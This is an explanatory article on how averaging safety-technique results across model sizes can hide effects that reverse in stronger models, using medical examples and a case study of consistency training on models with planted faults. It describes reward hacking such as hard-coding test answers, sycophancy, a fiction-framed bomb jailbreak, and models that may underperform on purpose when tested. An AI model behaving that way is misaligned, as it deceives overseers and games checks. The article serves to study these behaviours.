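# How pooling results across model scales hides safety effects that depend on capability

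## Safety techniques, model scale and pooled results

A safety technique is an intervention meant to curb one specified bad behaviour in a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The behaviour might be agreeing with a user's mistakes or cheating on a programming task. Developers have many such techniques, including training the model on examples of good conduct and adding a warning to its instructions.

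Researchers usually test a safety technique on models of different sizes and often summarise the results in one average. That average is misleading if the technique works in weak models but fails in strong ones. A badly composed average can even show the opposite of the effect found in every model in the study.

### How researchers measure an effect

The basic way to measure a technique's effect is to run one model on one set of prompts, first without the technique and then with it, and count the bad responses each time. The effect is the rate of bad responses with the technique minus the rate without it, in percentage points. If a model endorses a user's wrong answer on 30 of 100 prompts without the technique and on 18 with it, the effect is −12 points. The technique helps if the effect is negative and harms if it is positive. Models differ widely in how often they misbehave without the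 technique, and prompts differ widely in how much misbehaviour they provoke, so both are kept the same across the two runs. The technique is then the only planned difference, though the counts can also vary by chance because models generate text partly at random.

Africa and Mani (2026) use this definition in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They study a family of training methods that push a model to give similar answers to related inputs, and they compare the average probability of misbehaviour on a fixed set of prompts before and after training. Natural misbehaviour is hard to measure cleanly, so they first trained each model to show a chosen fault. Researchers call such a model a "model organism".

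Testing a safety technique on more than one model is useful because a result from a single model may be a quirk of how its developer trained it. The largest models are also expensive to run and more expensive to retrain, so much of the evidence comes from small ones. A developer wants to know whether that evidence carries over to the next, stronger model.

### Size, compute and capability

A model's scale can mean either its number of parameters or its training compute. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a 7B model has seven billion of them. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training.

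A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained by nearly the same recipe. The seven models that Africa and Mani tested include Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B parameters. Comparing those two comes close to isolating the effect of size. A comparison between the 8B Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, also among the seven, would mix the effect of size with differences in developer and training recipe.

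Capability is how well a model performs general tasks. No single benchmark captures it, and models soon reach the maximum score on most of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. The method can compare two models even if nobody ran them on the same benchmarks.

Capability used to track scale fairly closely. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pretraining when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and more compute at that stage reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) or later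 training in step-by-step reasoning.

Some figures from Anthropic show that a model's pretraining loss can be a poor guide to its capability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and more pretraining compute generally lowers it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. The Japanese news page oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates examples from Kaplan's post. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149).

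Parameter counts mislead in the same way. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a reader cites Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 as models whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. This is opinion, not measurement, but it is fairly safe to say that a newer, smaller model can outperform an older, larger one, so ranking models by size doesn't necessarily rank them by capability.

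### Groups, and effects that differ between them

A stratum is a group of models that the researcher analyses separately, such as those in one capability range or one family. Pooling means combining results from several strata into one number.

When the technique's effect differs between strata, statisticians call this effect modification or interaction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, which deals with clinical trials, distinguishes quantitative interactions, where the treatment helps every group but some more than others, from qualitative interactions, where it helps one group and is useless or harmful in another. Sign reversal is a qualitative interaction in which the effect is positive in one stratum and negative in another.

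Real examples from medicine are seldom clear-cut. *The Problem of Confounding* reports on babies whose mothers took the drug meclozine during pregnancy. Among girls, the odds of a hip defect were lower than without the drug (odds ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among boys, they appeared to be higher (1.16, interval 0.92 to 1.45). The two figures differ by more than chance would easily explain, but the interval for boys includes 1, the value for no effect. So there is decent evidence that the association differs by sex, but only weak evidence of harm to boys. Studies of AI models with few models in each stratum will often leave the same kind of uncertainty.

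Effect modification also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose that a technique halves the bad behaviour in two models, from 40% to 20% in one and from 10% to 5% in the other. The ratio is the same in both, but the difference is −20 percentage points in the first and −5 in the second. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if the treatment and the grouping variable both influence the outcome, the effect must vary between groups on at least one of the two scales. A claim that an effect "depends on capability" is therefore incomplete without the scale. Effects here are given in percentage points throughout.

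### Simpson's paradox in the kidney-stone data

Simpson's paradox is an association in pooled data that vanishes or reverses within the strata. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described it around 1900, and it takes its name from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The best-known real case comes from British urology. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones and counted a treatment as successful if after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Treatment A was open surgery. Treatment B was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon reaches the kidney through a small puncture in the skin. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, set out the results by size of stone:

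| | Treatment A (open surgery) | Treatment B (percutaneous) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on small stones and on large stones, and worse overall. (The table counts successes, so higher is better, the opposite of a rate of bad behaviour.)

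This happens because the two treatment groups had different shares of large stones, which are harder to treat whatever the method. Of the 350 patients who had open surgery, 263 (75%) had large stones, compared with 80 of the 350 percutaneous patients (23%). The bottom row therefore compares open surgery on mostly hard cases with percutaneous treatment on mostly easy ones.

Weighting both treatments' results to the same mix of cases corrects the comparison. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. With those weights, treatment A (open surgery) succeeds in about 83% of cases and treatment B in about 78%, so A does better overall, as it does for each stone size. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights the data in the same way and also favours open surgery.

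People find the reversal hard to accept because they reason, correctly, that a treatment that is better for every kind of patient must be better on average. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, trace the mistake to the word "average". The principle holds when both treatments are given to the same mix of patients, but an overall success rate reflects whatever mix each treatment received.

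### Two errors that are easy to confuse

The kidney-stone data show almost no effect modification. Treatment A leads by about six points on small stones and about four on large ones, so a surgeon who corrected for the mix of stone sizes could report a single lead of five points without being far off for either group.

Suppose a study tests a safety technique on one weak and one strong model, with 1,000 prompts for each model in each condition. In the weak model, the technique cuts the rate of bad behaviour from 40% to 22%, a drop of 18 percentage points. In the strong model, the rate rises from 15% to 25%, an increase of 10 points. The pooled rate falls by 4 points, from 27.5% to 23.5%, so the technique seems to help a little. The design is balanced, the comparison is fair, and the average is correct for these two models, but it would mislead anyone about to apply the technique to the strong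 one.

A safety effect that depends on model scale is an interaction, and pooling can hide it without producing Simpson's paradox. In Simpson's paradox, the association in the pooled data reverses in all of the subgroups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains. Differing effects alone cannot produce this reversal. The grouping variable must also be associated with the treatment, as kidney stone size was with the type of surgery in a standard example. If the proportion of treated cases is the same in every subgroup, a reversal is impossible.

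A study that runs every model with and without the technique on the same prompts starts with the same mix of models in both conditions. It can lose this balance later, for instance if one condition loses more failed runs than the other, or if the analyst takes baseline figures from a different set of models. Even with a balanced design, pooled results can hide differences in the technique's effect across model scales.

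The literature does not always distinguish Simpson's paradox from effect modification. *Yule-Simpson's Paradox in Research* (Goltz and Smith, 2010) warns that the paradox may occur wherever researchers aggregate data without accounting for potential moderators, another name for effect modifiers. That makes any overlooked interaction sound like an instance of the paradox. Steven Julious and Mark Mullee, quoted in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Charig, 1995), more accurately call it an extreme example of confounding, in which a third variable related to both treatment and outcome distorts the apparent relationship between them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls effect modification "entirely different from confounding".

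Confounding and interaction need different remedies. An analyst can remove confounding by reweighting the results and still report a single effect. Reweighting cannot show an interaction, because any set of weights still yields an average. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, treats effect modification as a finding in its own right and recommends reporting the effect at every level of the modifier. For a safety technique, that means reporting one effect for each level of capability. The same study can have both confounding and an interaction.

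### When the pooled figure is the right one

Stratified results are not always the better guide to action, and an analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone whether to use them or the pooled result. For kidney stones, the stratified results are the better guide because each patient's stone was already large or small before the operation, and the operation did not affect its size. An analyst has to know this from outside the table.

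The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the contraceptive pill and thrombosis, a blood-clotting condition. The pill raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. Pregnancy is a mediator, a step on the path from the treatment to the outcome. Researchers who want to estimate the pill's total effect should leave the data pooled, because splitting women by pregnancy leaves out the effect the pill has by preventing it. Yet a confounder and a mediator can produce the same table. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, concludes that the choice between pooling and splitting has to rest on background knowledge about causes, and that no statistical criterion can replace it.

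For safety techniques, this background knowledge is mostly easy to get. A developer fixes a model's size before anyone applies the technique, and the usual techniques do not change it, so size cannot be a mediator. Capability needs more care because some training methods make a model worse at general tasks. If a researcher measures capability after training, the technique may already have moved some models from one capability group to another.

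Such movement between groups can lower every group's average while the overall average rises. This happened with the SAT, an American college admission test. Between 1992 and 2002 the average verbal score rose from 501 to 516, but it fell among students in every band of school grades. Grade inflation had moved the best students in each band into the band above, which lowered each band's average without anyone doing worse. It is therefore safest to group models by their capability before the technique was applied.

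Anyone who runs or judges a study of this kind first needs to understand the arithmetic of pooling, and then needs a reason to expect that the technique will or will not keep working as models improve. The next steps are to choose the models and check that the test still measures the same thing in the stronger ones, which may recognise a test or underperform on purpose. It is worth deciding how to group the models and estimating the effect at each level of capability only after these steps.

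## How pooling hides or reverses an effect

### A benefit and a harm in one average

If a study runs every model both with and without the technique, the pooled effect is a weighted average of the effects in the strata:

pooled effect = (weight of stratum 1 × effect in stratum 1) + (weight of stratum 2 × effect in stratum 2) + …

The weights add up to 1. When every model counts equally, a stratum's weight is its share of the models in the study.

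A hypothetical technique cuts bad behaviour in weak models from 40% to 25%, an effect of −15 percentage points, but raises it in strong models from 10% to 16%, an effect of +6. Because strong models cost more to run, the researchers test eight weak models and only two strong ones. The pooled effect is 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × 6 = −10.8 points, which looks like a clear success. With five models of each kind, the pooled effect would be −4.5 points, even though the technique's effect on each kind of model is the same.

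The average reaches zero when weak models make up 6/21, or 29%, of the sample. In general, this break-even share is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. The pooled average would show harm only if more than 71% of the models were strong, which is unlikely in a study on a limited budget.

Statisticians often weight each result by its precision instead of counting every model equally. A rate near 0% varies less by chance than a rate near 50%, so strong models, which misbehave less, get more weight. With five models of each kind and 1,000 prompts per model in each condition, precision weighting changes the pooled effect from −4.5 to −1.2 points. Adding up the raw counts instead gives the most weight to whichever model answered the most prompts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of the same problem in medicine, where the patients in the largest study may not resemble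 the people the treatment is for.

Scholars disagree about whether such an average means anything. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober dismissed average effects as a "sorry excuse for a causal concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with their opponent John Dupré, holding that an average effect is a genuine effect for the population as a whole, even if the cause does the opposite in many parts of that population. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) write in *Interpretation of interaction* that when a treatment interacts with a fixed characteristic of the people studied, averaging over that characteristic "may be essentially meaningless". In one of their examples, men who drank a lot of coffee had about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease (relative risk 0.34), while women who did so had no reduction (1.09).

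Both views are reasonable, but the stricter one is usually the better guide for safety techniques. A health ministry might have some use for the average effect across men and women, because they exist in known proportions. In a study of models, however, the proportion of weak to strong models depends on what the researchers chose or could afford.

Berrington de González and Cox also describe an effect that reverses along a graded variable, as one would expect with capability. In a large British study, use of one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54), little difference among overweight women (1.07), and a lower risk among obese women (0.67). A single relative risk for all women would hide both the increase and the decrease.

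*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The aggregate results show no such spillover, but splitting them by context reveals significant deterioration in ambiguous situations for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but the deterioration appears only in some contexts, so it looks more like an interaction hidden by pooling. Africa and Mani's work on consistency training contains another case.

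### A reversal caused by unequal testing

In the next invented example, the technique does harm in both strata, and the pooled data make it look very effective:

| | Bad responses without the technique | Bad responses with the technique | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 320 of 800 (40%) | 88 of 200 (44%) | +4 |
| Strong models | 20 of 200 (10%) | 104 of 800 (13%) | +3 |
| All models | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 192 of 1,000 (19.2%) | −14.8 |

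This is Simpson's paradox, as in the kidney-stone data. The two conditions give the strata different weights:

- without the technique: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%
- with the technique: 0.2 × 44% + 0.8 × 13% = 19.2%

Reweighting, as with the kidney stones, separates the technique's effect from the effect of the mix. If the untreated condition had the treated condition's mix, its rate would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. The change in mix alone therefore lowers the rate by 18 points, from 34% to 16%. The technique then raises it by 3.2 points, from 16% to 19.2%. These two changes add up to the −14.8 points in the table.

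An analyst who collects published results could easily end up with such a table unintentionally. Older papers might supply most of the untreated results, on weak models, and newer papers most of the treated results, on strong models.

The remedy is to test every model with and without the technique on the same number of prompts. With 500 prompts in each of the four cells, the pooled rate rises 3.5 points, from 25% to 28.5%, which is a fair summary of the separate effects of +4 and +3. But the study with eight weak and two strong models already had this design, and it still reported an effect of −10.8 points.

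A quick check can reveal that the mix of strata differs between conditions. If every stratum has the same ratio of treated to untreated cases, the pooled effect in percentage points must lie between the smallest and largest stratum effects, according to a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to I. J. Good and Yashaswini Mittal. A pooled effect of −14.8 is outside the range from +3 to +4, so the mix must differ. The check cannot detect that pooling has hidden effects with opposite signs, because the pooled effect can still fall within the range, as −10.8 does between −15 and +6.

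The stratum rates also show whether a reversal is possible. Pooling cannot reverse the effect if every rate with the technique is higher than every rate without it, or if every one is lower. In the table, the rates run from 13% to 44% with the technique and from 10% to 40% without it. Whenever the ranges overlap, as they do here, some division of the prompts will produce a reversal.

Simulations by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman, which the encyclopedia cites, suggest that full reversals occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That figure is not very reassuring for safety research, because capability often affects both how much a model misbehaves and whether anyone has tried the technique on it, and a reversal needs both links.

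### Trends across model families

Some studies plot a result against model size and fit one straight line through all the models. The slope of that line combines how the result changes with size within a family and how families of larger models differ from families of smaller ones.

Suppose that two invented families have the following rates of bad behaviour, with size counted in doublings from the smallest model:

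| | Sizes | Bad behaviour (%) | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0, 1, 2 | 30, 28, 26 | −2 |
| Family B | 2, 3, 4 | 50, 48, 46 | −2 |
| Both families, one line | 0 to 4 | 26 to 50 | +5.2 |

Larger models behave better within each family, but the line fitted to both families together shows them behaving much worse. This happens because family B has the larger models and also misbehaves more at every size, perhaps because of how its developer trained it.

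The pooled slope follows a simple formula:

pooled slope = L × (within-family slope) + (1 − L) × (between-family slope)

L is the share of the variance in size that is within families. Strezhnev (2026) derives an equivalent version of the result in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* and credits it to a 1978 paper by the economist Yair Mundlak.

The squared distances of the models' sizes from the overall average size, 2, add up to 10. The squared distances from each family's own average (1 for family A, 3 for family B) add up to 4, so L is 4/10, or 0.4. The between-family slope is the slope of the line through the two family averages. Family B is on average 2 doublings larger and 20 points worse, so that slope is +10 points per doubling. The pooled slope is therefore 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 10 = +5.2.

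In this example, the pooled slope would have the right sign only if L exceeded 0.83. The surest way to raise L is to choose families that cover the same sizes. If family B also had sizes 0, 1 and 2 and kept its three rates, L would be 1 and the pooled slope would be −2, even though family B would still misbehave far more.

The formula's one technical condition is that the between-group slope must weight each group by its number of members, as *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) shows for grouped data in general. The weighting makes no difference with two families, because only one line passes through two points. With three or more, the formula no longer holds exactly if an analyst gives a family of two models the same weight as a family of eight.

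Differences between families can easily outweigh the effect of size. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested models on medical exam questions, pairing a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. On questions from the US licensing exam, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%. These two models are almost the same size, yet the gap between them was wider than the gap between any small model and its larger partner. (The Qwen model is also 20 months newer, so this is partly a difference between generations.)

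Pooling across groups can also hide a relationship. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of African-language text, screens statistics of a model's internal representations as possible predictors of problem difficulty. One statistic had a correlation of +0.296 with the target measure when all languages were pooled but only +0.061 within languages, and about 76% of its variance lay between languages. Another had a pooled correlation of almost zero (−0.009) but −0.127 within languages, although only 4% of its variance lay between them. Neither within-language correlation is strong, but an analyst who relied on the pooled figures would have kept the first statistic and discarded the second, which has the stronger correlation within languages. Pooling can therefore mislead even when little of a statistic's variance lies between groups, if the groups differ enough in other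 ways.

An analyst can remove the between-family part by letting each family have its own starting level and fitting one common slope. In the invented example, this gives −2. But the common slope is still an average over families. If bad behaviour fell by 2 points per doubling in family A and rose by 2 in family B, the common slope would be zero, which would again hide that the two families trend in opposite directions.

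The same arithmetic applies if the plot shows the technique's effect rather than the rate of bad behaviour. A pooled line might then make a technique appear to fail as models grow when it only works less well on one developer's models, which happen to be large.

### Counting improvements and averaging ranks

Some studies report the share of models or test runs that improved, which statisticians call vote counting. In the invented study with eight weak and two strong models, 80% of the models improved, but a reader given only that figure cannot tell that the two strongest got worse, or by how much. Vote counting can even give the opposite result from the average. If bad behaviour fell by 1 point in each of eight models and rose by 20 points in each of the other two, 80% of the models would have improved, but bad behaviour would have risen by 3.2 points on average.

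In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for medical reviews, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) accept vote counting only as a fallback, mainly for when studies report the direction of an effect but not its size. The count ignores the size of each effect and each study. The usual significance test for it, the sign test, checks only for any evidence of an effect, by testing whether improvements and deteriorations depart from an even split. If a technique has opposite effects on five weak and five strong models, the split is even and the test finds nothing, although the effect on every model is substantial. Even eight improvements out of ten fall short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.11).

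McKenzie and Brennan reject outright the practice of counting only statistically significant improvements. A small study that finds the same effect as a large one may not reach significance and so be counted as showing no benefit. They also point out that authors often count studies this way without noticing, in phrases such as "most studies found".

Researchers who compare several techniques often rank them on each model or dataset and average the ranks, which also discards the size of the differences. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) illustrates the problem with made-up accuracy figures. Method A narrowly beats method B on 30 datasets (0.81 against 0.80) but does far worse on ten others (0.10 against 0.95). Method A gets the better average rank, 1.25 against 1.75, but its average accuracy is only 0.63, compared with 0.84 for B. If the 30 datasets were weak models and the ten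 were strong ones, a developer who followed the ranks would choose the technique that fails on strong models.

Average ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) gives an example in which algorithm B does better on ten datasets and algorithm A on ten others, with the same average performance. A test of A and B alone shows no difference (p = 1). When the comparison includes three more algorithms, the same test shows B to be significantly better than A, though the results for A and B have not changed.

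This also happens with real algorithms. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) describes how replacing one competitor with another moved the time-series classifier DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime and made the difference between them statistically significant. Researchers can also improve their own method's average rank by adding a weaker version of it to the comparison. A safety technique's ordinary average effect at least does not change when someone adds an unrelated technique to the comparison.

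### Percentage points and odds ratios

Differences and ratios can disagree about whether an effect varies between strata. Odds ratios are a third common measure, and they can disagree with both. Let a and b be the rates of bad behaviour in a weak model without and with the technique, and c and d the same rates in a strong model. Following the definitions in Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales*, there is no interaction

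- in percentage points if b − a = d − c
- as a ratio of rates if b/a = d/c
- as an odds ratio if [b/(1 − b)] / [a/(1 − a)] = [d/(1 − d)] / [c/(1 − c)]

The odds of a bad response are the rate of bad responses divided by the rate of acceptable ones, so a bad-response rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds with the technique divided by the odds without it.

The measures disagree most near 0% and 100%. Suppose that an invented technique halves the odds of bad behaviour in every model:

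| Rate without the technique | Rate with the technique | Odds ratio | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.1% | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.5 | −16.7 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.5 | −4.7 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.5 | −1.0 |

If stronger models have lower rates, an analyst working in percentage points will report that the technique becomes less effective as models improve, while one working in odds ratios will report that it works equally well on all of them. An effect that is constant in percentage points can also vary in odds ratios. A drop of 5 points means an odds ratio of 0.82 for a model that starts at 50%, but 0.16 for one that starts at 6%.

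This problem arises in Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical study, where the effect of removing answer choices on the gap between larger and smaller models depends on the measure. Larger models led smaller ones by 10.1 points on multiple-choice questions and by 13.4 points when the models had to answer without seeing the choices, and the lead grew for all six developers. It did not grow on the odds scale, because multiple-choice scores were already close to the maximum. A rough calculation from the study's averages gives an odds ratio between larger and smaller models of about 2.0 with the choices and 1.7 without them.

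Statisticians call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes it disappear. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example with simulated data in which two variables interact significantly in their effect on an outcome but show no sign of interaction in their effect on its logarithm.

Berrington de González and Cox explain that changing the scale of measurement cannot remove a sign reversal. If the rate of bad behaviour falls in weak models and rises in strong ones, so do its odds and its logarithm. A reversal is therefore much stronger evidence that capability matters than an effect that merely shrinks. But Berrington de González and Cox advise against ignoring interactions that a change of scale can remove, since a difference in the size of an effect can matter a great deal in practice.

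They suggest choosing a scale that is easy to interpret and suits the purpose of the study. In one of their examples, smokers had 21.7 times the lung cancer risk of people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos, asbestos workers had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times. The combined figure is far below the 221 expected from multiplying the two separate risks, but fairly close to the 30.9 expected from adding the two increases to the baseline risk. The original researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The number of extra cancers matters for that purpose, so the additive scale is the right one, and it shows no clear interaction.

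Percentage points have the same advantage for safety techniques, because they give the number of bad responses that a technique prevents or causes per hundred prompts. But a model that misbehaves on 2% of prompts cannot improve by more than 2 points, so a small effect in a strong model may only mean that there was little left to fix. Readers can tell this apart from a real failure only if they know how often the model misbehaves without the technique.

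Analysts should also expect tests for interaction to reject a constant effect more often when they measure effects in percentage points, because fewer combinations of the four rates are compatible with a constant effect on that scale. Ding and VanderWeele calculated how many combinations are compatible on each scale, and found the fewest for percentage-point differences and the most for odds ratios. Their calculation treats all combinations as equally likely, which, as they acknowledge, may not match real data.

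Pooling can also move an odds ratio closer to 1, even when every model gets equal testing. Suppose a technique lowers bad behaviour from 90% to 50% in a weak model and from 50% to 10% in a strong one. The odds ratio is 1/9 in both. In the pooled data, the rate falls from 70% to 30%, and the odds ratio is only about 1/5.4. The drop is 40 percentage points in each model and in the pooled data. An analyst who sees the odds ratio change after pooling might wrongly suspect confounding.

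### When pooling is harmless

A pooled effect in percentage points is a good summary if each stratum has the same share of the prompts in both conditions and the effect is about the same in every stratum. If the shares match but the effects differ in size, though not in sign, the pooled figure still gives the right direction but not the right size for any particular model.

Pooling can also be right when the effects differ, if the weights match the decision. A company that must switch a technique on or off for all its models at once might weight each model by its share of user traffic. The average would then correctly predict the change in the total number of bad responses, even if the technique made some models worse.

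Dividing total bad responses by total prompts gives the same result as averaging the models' rates only in special cases. Yuan and colleagues identify two such cases, when every model answers the same number of prompts and when every model has the same rate. Otherwise, the two results can differ widely. For example, if one model gives 30 bad responses to 100 prompts and another gives 10 to 900, their combined rate is 4%, but their average rate is 15.6%.

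The pooled slope equals the within-family slope if the families have the same average size, or if the between-family slope happens to equal the within-family slope. Even then, if the slope differs from family to family, the pooled slope hides those differences.

Readers cannot check any of these conditions from the pooled figure alone. For each stratum, they need the number of models and prompts and the rates with and without the technique. To check for a trend, they also need each model's family and size.

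## A published case: consistency training on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

The consistency-training study by Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute contains a pooled result that hides a reversal in the largest models. They presented the study in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its appendices give enough detail for readers to break down the pooled result.

### What consistency training does

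Consistency training pushes a model to give similar answers to different versions of a question, or across several attempts at the same one. Nobody has to write correct answers, which saves the cost of labeling.

Consistency training can serve as a safety technique because some faults appear only under certain wordings. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give the example of a model that refuses to help build a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. Training the model to treat the second request like the first teaches it to refuse both. If the model is unsafe even on the plain request, the training can make it consistently unsafe, so Irpan and colleagues used only prompts on which the model was already safe.

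Africa and Mani started from models that already had a fault, and asked whether consistency training would weaken or entrench it.

### Four faults, seven models and seven methods

They planted four faults, each by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples:

| Fault | Training examples | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | Answers that cheat on harmless tasks | 24 tasks that invite cheating, such as hard-coding the answers to a software test | 76.1% |
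| Emergent misalignment (broad misconduct after narrow training) | 3,000 pieces of subtly risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes) | About 20 arithmetic problems, with the model confirming users' correct answers | Similar problems in which the user is wrong | 77.6% |
| Spurious correlation (relying on a misleading clue) | Restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" goes with a good rating | Reviews that break the pattern | 40.3% |

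Five of the seven models have 7 to 20 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-OSS-20B, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The other two are the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The Instruct versions have had further training to follow instructions and human preferences.

Each of the five smaller models received each fault five times, with a different random seed each time. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, so repeating it with new seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. The 70B models had only one seed per fault because of the cost. That makes 100 small faulty models (5 models × 4 faults × 5 seeds) and 8 large ones (2 models × 4 faults × 1 seed).

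Five of the seven methods are "label-generation" methods. The faulty model answers new prompts (500 in the paper's worked example), the method selects or edits the answers, and the model then trains on them. The methods differ in the middle step:

- Self-confidence: the model writes three answers, and the method keeps the one whose wording the model rated most probable.
- Diverse decoding: the model writes three answers using three different procedures for choosing words, and a separate ranking model picks one.
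- Multi-view consistency: the model answers directly, then with step-by-step reasoning, then in a structured data format. The direct answer stays only if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- Self-refinement: the model drafts an answer, then reviews and improves it.
- Self-rewarding: the model writes one answer and scores it from 0 to 5, and the score becomes part of the training text.

The other two are "regularisation" methods, which build the requirement for agreement into the training objective. Both use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an added cue that tends to provoke the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the cued prompt as it does to the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, does the same for the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt.

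### The pooled result for reward hacking

Africa and Mani mainly report the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent, which is a form of vote counting. They chose it because the effects varied so much. Diverse decoding, for example, reduced reward hacking by 27.7 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

Reward hacking fell in 111 of 175 runs, or 63%, significantly more than half (p < 0.001). The abstract therefore states that consistency training "generally suppresses" reward hacking.

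Those 175 runs belong to three very different groups. The paper does not print the following split, but it follows by subtraction from the paper's tables. The p-values for the groups and the averages in the first and last rows are also calculated from its figures.

| | Runs that improved | p against 50% | Mean effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT and BCT, 7–20B models | 39 of 40 (98%) | < 0.001 | −52 |
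| Label generation, 7–20B models | 72 of 125 (58%) | 0.11 | −9 |
| Label generation, 70B models | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0.002 | +23 |
| All runs | 111 of 175 (63%) | < 0.001 | −17 |

The pooled significance comes almost entirely from ACT and BCT. Label generation on the smaller models did not differ significantly from an even split, but that average combines methods with different results. Diverse decoding and self-refinement each improved 20 of 25 runs, while the other three methods together improved 32 of 75.

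At 70B, every run got worse, by 23.0 points on average, including both runs with diverse decoding, the method with the largest average benefit among the five on smaller models. But the 70B runs make up only 6% of the total, so they have little effect on the pooled average of −17. Pooling only the label-generation runs gives 72 of 135 (53%, p = 0.49), which would suggest that these methods make no difference at any size.

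Pooling hides an interaction here. This is not Simpson's paradox, because the pooled effect has the same sign as the effects in two of the three groups.

The comparison between 7–20B and 70B also mixes model families, because both of the large models are Llamas. But the contrast is sharper within Llama 3.1 alone, so differences between developers cannot explain the reversal. Averaged over the five label-generation methods, the effect on reward hacking was −16.0 points for the 8B base model, −14.9 for 8B Instruct, and +23.0 for the two 70B models together.

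### The missing runs at 70B

According to a summary of the design, all seven methods ran on all seven models, but the results contain no ACT or BCT runs at 70B. ACT and BCT worked best against reward hacking, but their effect on the largest models is unknown.

Irpan and colleagues applied both to a frontier model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) from 67.8% to 2.9%. This shows that BCT can work on a strong model, but vulnerability to jailbreaks is a different fault, and the training used only prompts the model already handled safely. Another technique in their comparison, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was very effective against sycophancy in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but did worst of all on Gemini.

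ACT and BCT may also have damaged the small models' general ability. After training, these models averaged 28% (ACT) and 26% (BCT) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The label-generation models averaged about 52%. A model that has lost most of its general ability may stop cheating because it can no longer do the tasks. This is only a suspicion, because a second table, broken down by model, gives much lower scores for the label-generation runs too. But it is another reason not to generalize from the 40 ACT and BCT runs to the other 135.

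### The other three faults

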